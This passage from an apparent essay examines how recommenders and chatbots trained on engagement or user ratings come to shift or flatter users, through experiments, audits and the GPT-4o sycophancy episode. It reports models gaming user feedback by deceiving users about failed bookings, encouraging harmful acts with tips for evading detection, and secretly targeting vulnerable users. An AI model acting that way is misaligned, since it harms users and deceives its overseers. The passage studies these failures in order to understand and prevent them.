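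The unpenalized long-run recommender got the most engagement by serving items that the original users would, on balance, not have valued. The penalty reversed this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which the team describes as slight but which leaves the recommender below even the short-sighted one. Because a real company couldn't observe its users' preferences directly, the team also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from their past choices. There the penalty reduced engagement by about 14% and still prevented most of the shift. The learned model's estimates were somewhat too favorable to the unpenalized recommender, but they ranked the two correctly.

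Like the penalty Max Harms suggested, this one discourages welcome changes. The natural course is also hard to define. Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology and economics in *Constructive Alignment* to argue that people form preferences through interaction with tools, media and one another, and that even asking people what they want can alter the answer. If so, there is no neutral course of development to use as the standard. Even a random feed shapes people, and designers who choose it are judging which influences to allow.

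The other remedy gives the system no credit for gains that pass through changes in the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs may be an example. Their method scores an action as if the delicate variables Z had developed as they would have under some default action d:

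score(a) = E[X if the system does a, with Z set as d would set it]

They illustrate this with an agent racing against a melting ice cream. The long path to it earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one, but it will use the short path if the person falls in for some other reason. In the same way, a recommender could respond to a user's new interest in politics without having any reason to create it. A frozen model of the user's original tastes, which Kasirzadeh and Evans criticize for going out of date, would not adapt to the new interest.

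Farquhar and his co-authors tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They still drifted because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics. The method removes the incentive to change users, which makes a system safe only if unintended changes are unlikely to do harm. If the article that would most interest someone today would also radicalize them, the path-specific recommender would still show it, whereas a penalty on preference shifts would count against it.

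The method also requires a causal model, since experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one step. And someone has to decide which variables are delicate. The three researchers didn't count users' loyalty as delicate, because they thought it fair for a service to build loyalty by being good. Their recommender therefore kept its incentive to change who uses the service.

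### Evidence from real platforms

A platform can show people worse content without changing them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry and partisan content, but it may have given people more of what they already agreed with. The audit tested what people see and how they react, so it can't show whether the ranking had changed their tastes.

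People can click on things they don't value even if their tastes stay fixed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to engage and whose impulsive side decides for how long. In one example, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer keeps them listening for thirty songs and calm music for ten. If they accept whatever is played, the service earns more by playing the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the service, they would have to refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time, giving up some enjoyment at each refusal.

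Shirali shows that this effort is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead, and that a signal of disinterest that takes a little work, such as an extra click, makes it considerably easier. The service in this example exploits a weakness the listener already has, and a recommender with no incentive to change its users would still do so.

Researchers have to assign feeds to people at random and then examine them to find out whether a feed changes them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and 4,965 completed the study.

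About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the questions on policy and current events, there was a small shift of 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any political attitude.

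The researchers suggest that part of this asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see on a chronological feed. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram detected no effect on attitudes or polarization. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and people saw different political content and used the platforms less. That experiment could detect only those changes in users that turning the algorithm off would undo. Differences between the people who choose each feed could also account for some of the asymmetry on X.

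The lack of an effect on partisan hostility counts against Russell's larger claim, though only for one platform over seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues cite another study in which researchers did change such feelings by moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in X's feed.

The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change its users' opinions, but it does not show user maximization, because the opinions may have shifted as a side effect of showing people engaging posts. The new follows come closer to Russell's mechanism, since a feed that leads someone to follow an activist may gain a steady supply of posts that person will open. A test for user maximization could give some people a recommender trained on long-run engagement and others one trained only on the next click, then check whether the first group changed more and whether those changes produced any extra clicks.

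## Chatbots trained on user feedback

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Its developers then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each answer the model writes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to get these scores. People judge a sample of answers, and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements. The preference model can score far more answers than people could read.

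Paid annotators have supplied most of these judgements, often by choosing the better of two answers. A user who presses thumbs up is rating a single answer to their own question, and may have wanted a particular reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model can also learn different tricks for different users, because it may have a good deal of information about them from the conversation or a stored profile. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

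As before, let Hₐ be the person as answer a leaves them, and R their rating. Training a policy p directly on users' ratings maximizes

X(p) = E[R(a, Hₐ)], where a is an answer that p gives

Approval-directed agents were meant to avoid this objective, because an answer can raise X by changing the user who rates it. With a fixed preference model R̂, the objective is E[R̂(a)]. The chatbot can't change R̂ by talking to anyone, but it can still find answers that R̂ overrates. If the annotators preferred answers that agreed with them, R̂ will also rate such answers higher.

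Neither kind of training requires the chatbot to plan. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 5% of its answers, and users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the rest. If developers retrain it to imitate only the approved answers, flattery rises to 7.3%. After ten rounds it reaches 75%, even though the chatbot has never predicted a rating.

Some groups of real raters favor agreement more strongly than others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three sets of human judgements. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one, as a share of all comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points for crowdworkers who imagined having asked the question, 8.6 for real users of a site that compares chatbots, and 1.5 for annotators from five countries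 in a project on diverse values. Much of the preference came from cases where agreeing was right. But when someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the site's users favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by 3.4, while the annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. The groups judged different conversations, so their roles may not explain the whole difference.

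### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when developers train it directly on user ratings. They built four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a wish to gamble, steal or take drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
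| Booking | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked with simulated users, and another language model, told to take the user's perspective, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two answers to the same question. They repeated the cycle with new conversations until ratings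 stopped rising.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of selling medication from work. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to avoid detection through the inventory. Similar behavior appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In most of these cases the model exploits an existing weakness in how the user gives ratings. The team therefore calls the behavior "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to the user. The advice setting is closer to Yudkowsky's user manipulation. The team scored whole conversations, so a first reply that persuaded someone to start smoking got credit for the better ratings they gave afterwards. Under MONA, the reply would not get that credit.

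The team then made only some users in the therapy setting vulnerable. Notes shown to the model described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly. This kind of harm doesn't show up in averages, and the model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

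The model could target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, half the users were vulnerable, and their only other difference from the rest was that they preferred red to blue. The model learned to target people who liked red. In another, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

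Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The team also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini often missed this, even though the team had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

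The experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. The researchers designed the conditions that rewarded harmful behavior, and they concede that some are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that lead to better ratings. They argue that the 2% result makes this matter less, because a small minority of users rewarding harmful answers would be enough to produce the behavior. As evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

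### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed this behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and reported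 no comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it largely because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such trials compare versions partly by thumbs-up ratings and usage, so user approval influenced the chatbot both in training and in the decision to release it. Krueger and colleagues had simulated this kind of selection between versions.

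On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people later regret, but it could also reward the model for changing its users, as long-run clicks do for a recommender.

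### Effects on people

The best evidence on how sycophantic answers affect people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

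The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute they read about, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

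Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers, rating them 9–15% higher in quality across the experiments. After the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments with similar results. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and raised their opinion of themselves, and people rated those chatbots as less biased.

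The claim that people prefer answers that serve them worse is strongest for the written disputes, where a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chats, some participants may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism.

Ratings from actual use fit the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Distorted beliefs were the most common kind, and severe cases of it made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three got a higher share of thumbs up than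 average.

Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average after something the chatbot said had led them to act against their own values, often because they regretted it. The weakness of having Hₐ as the judge is that people can mark a chatbot down for harm they notice, but have no reason to complain about a falsehood they have come to believe.

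Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one repeatedly, and picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers, up to 32, did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. Unlike the raw thumbs-up data, the preference model showed no clear bias toward disempowering answers, but it did little to reduce them.

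### Changes since 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a launch over bad behavior even when user trials looked good. It trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, not to agree in cases that would normally lead to over-agreement. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction.

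For its October 2026 results, the Meta team gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing when it should object. The newest models tested included Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. Developers can therefore make this behavior rare, at least on a test like this, but the range doesn't show whether the rate is changing over time.

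Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user made all 14 models agree more, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. As chatbots remember more about their users, they may become more sycophantic without any further training.

Developers now also rely less on human ratings alone, and often have an AI judge score answers against written criteria. This removes the user's response from the objective, but the criteria can still reward agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness, that they considered likely to encourage sycophancy, and asked a Claude model to write criteria for them. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Small models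 trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria favoring the opposite values. Values picked at random had no consistent effect.

Evidence from everyday use is less encouraging. Among the user-rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share that were potentially disempowering rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in the users, or in which users chose to leave ratings. OpenAI's comparison, which suggests that sycophancy has declined, is more direct evidence, but it covers only OpenAI's models and uses OpenAI's own test.

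### Habit or plan

A chatbot may flatter users because flattery earned good ratings in training, or because it predicts that flattery will earn a good rating now. The first is a habit, like the one in the worked example above. The second is the kind of choice that Yudkowsky attributed to an advanced planner. If flattery no longer earned good ratings, a planner should stop flattering, but a chatbot acting from habit might continue.

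*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a test of this kind, which varied who the model believed would see and judge its answer. Models kept relying on the user's claims even when they were no longer acting as that user's assistant and had less reason to please the user. This suggests that some sycophancy comes from treating a user's claim as better evidence than it is. Sycophancy with this cause is harder to remove, because a model that learns to discount what users tell it may become worse at using information it needs.

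Of these chatbots, the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings are the most likely to show planning. The team gave one model a private space to reason before it answered. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and often expressed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. But the model hadn't used such reasoning during training, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. The team suspects that the model was rationalizing behavior it had already learned. The experiment with favorite colors supports this, because liking red doesn't suggest that a person is easy to manipulate, so the model could only have learned that link from the ratings.

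The GPT-4o episode can also be explained without planning, since OpenAI's explanation involves only a change in what training rewarded. Cheng and colleagues measured how models reply and how people react, and those results would look the same whether or not the models were planning.

### Yudkowsky on chatbots and delusions

In 2025, newspapers reported on people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots. The New York Times found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of which nine led to hospitalization and three to death, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, said such cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, but also occur in others, typically after many hours of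 use.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discussed these cases in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They saw no sign that chatbots were pursuing a strategy. They noted, for example, that a chatbot that had captivated a hedge fund manager didn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. They were concerned that a chatbot can explain why no one should encourage a person's delusions and then encourage them anyway, and that flattery continued for months while OpenAI was trying to stop it. They expected companies to suppress the problem eventually, but they took it as evidence that AIs don't end up with the goals developers train for, and that this mismatch will become dangerous in more capable systems.

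*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* (2025), a LessWrong post, argues that coverage of ChatGPT psychosis had the hallmarks of a moral panic. ChatGPT had about 122 million daily users by one estimate, so some people would have a first psychotic episode around the time they started using it. The post treats sycophancy as a real problem with an ordinary cause. People like praise, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give it. The post suggests training models on written principles instead.

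On this second reading, the training worked, and the problem was what people rewarded. OpenAI's account of the April update supports this reading, since it named user ratings as a likely contributor to the flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the flattery continued after OpenAI rolled back the update. But OpenAI was already using whether users liked an answer as one of its reward signals, so the older model may have learned to flatter in the same way.
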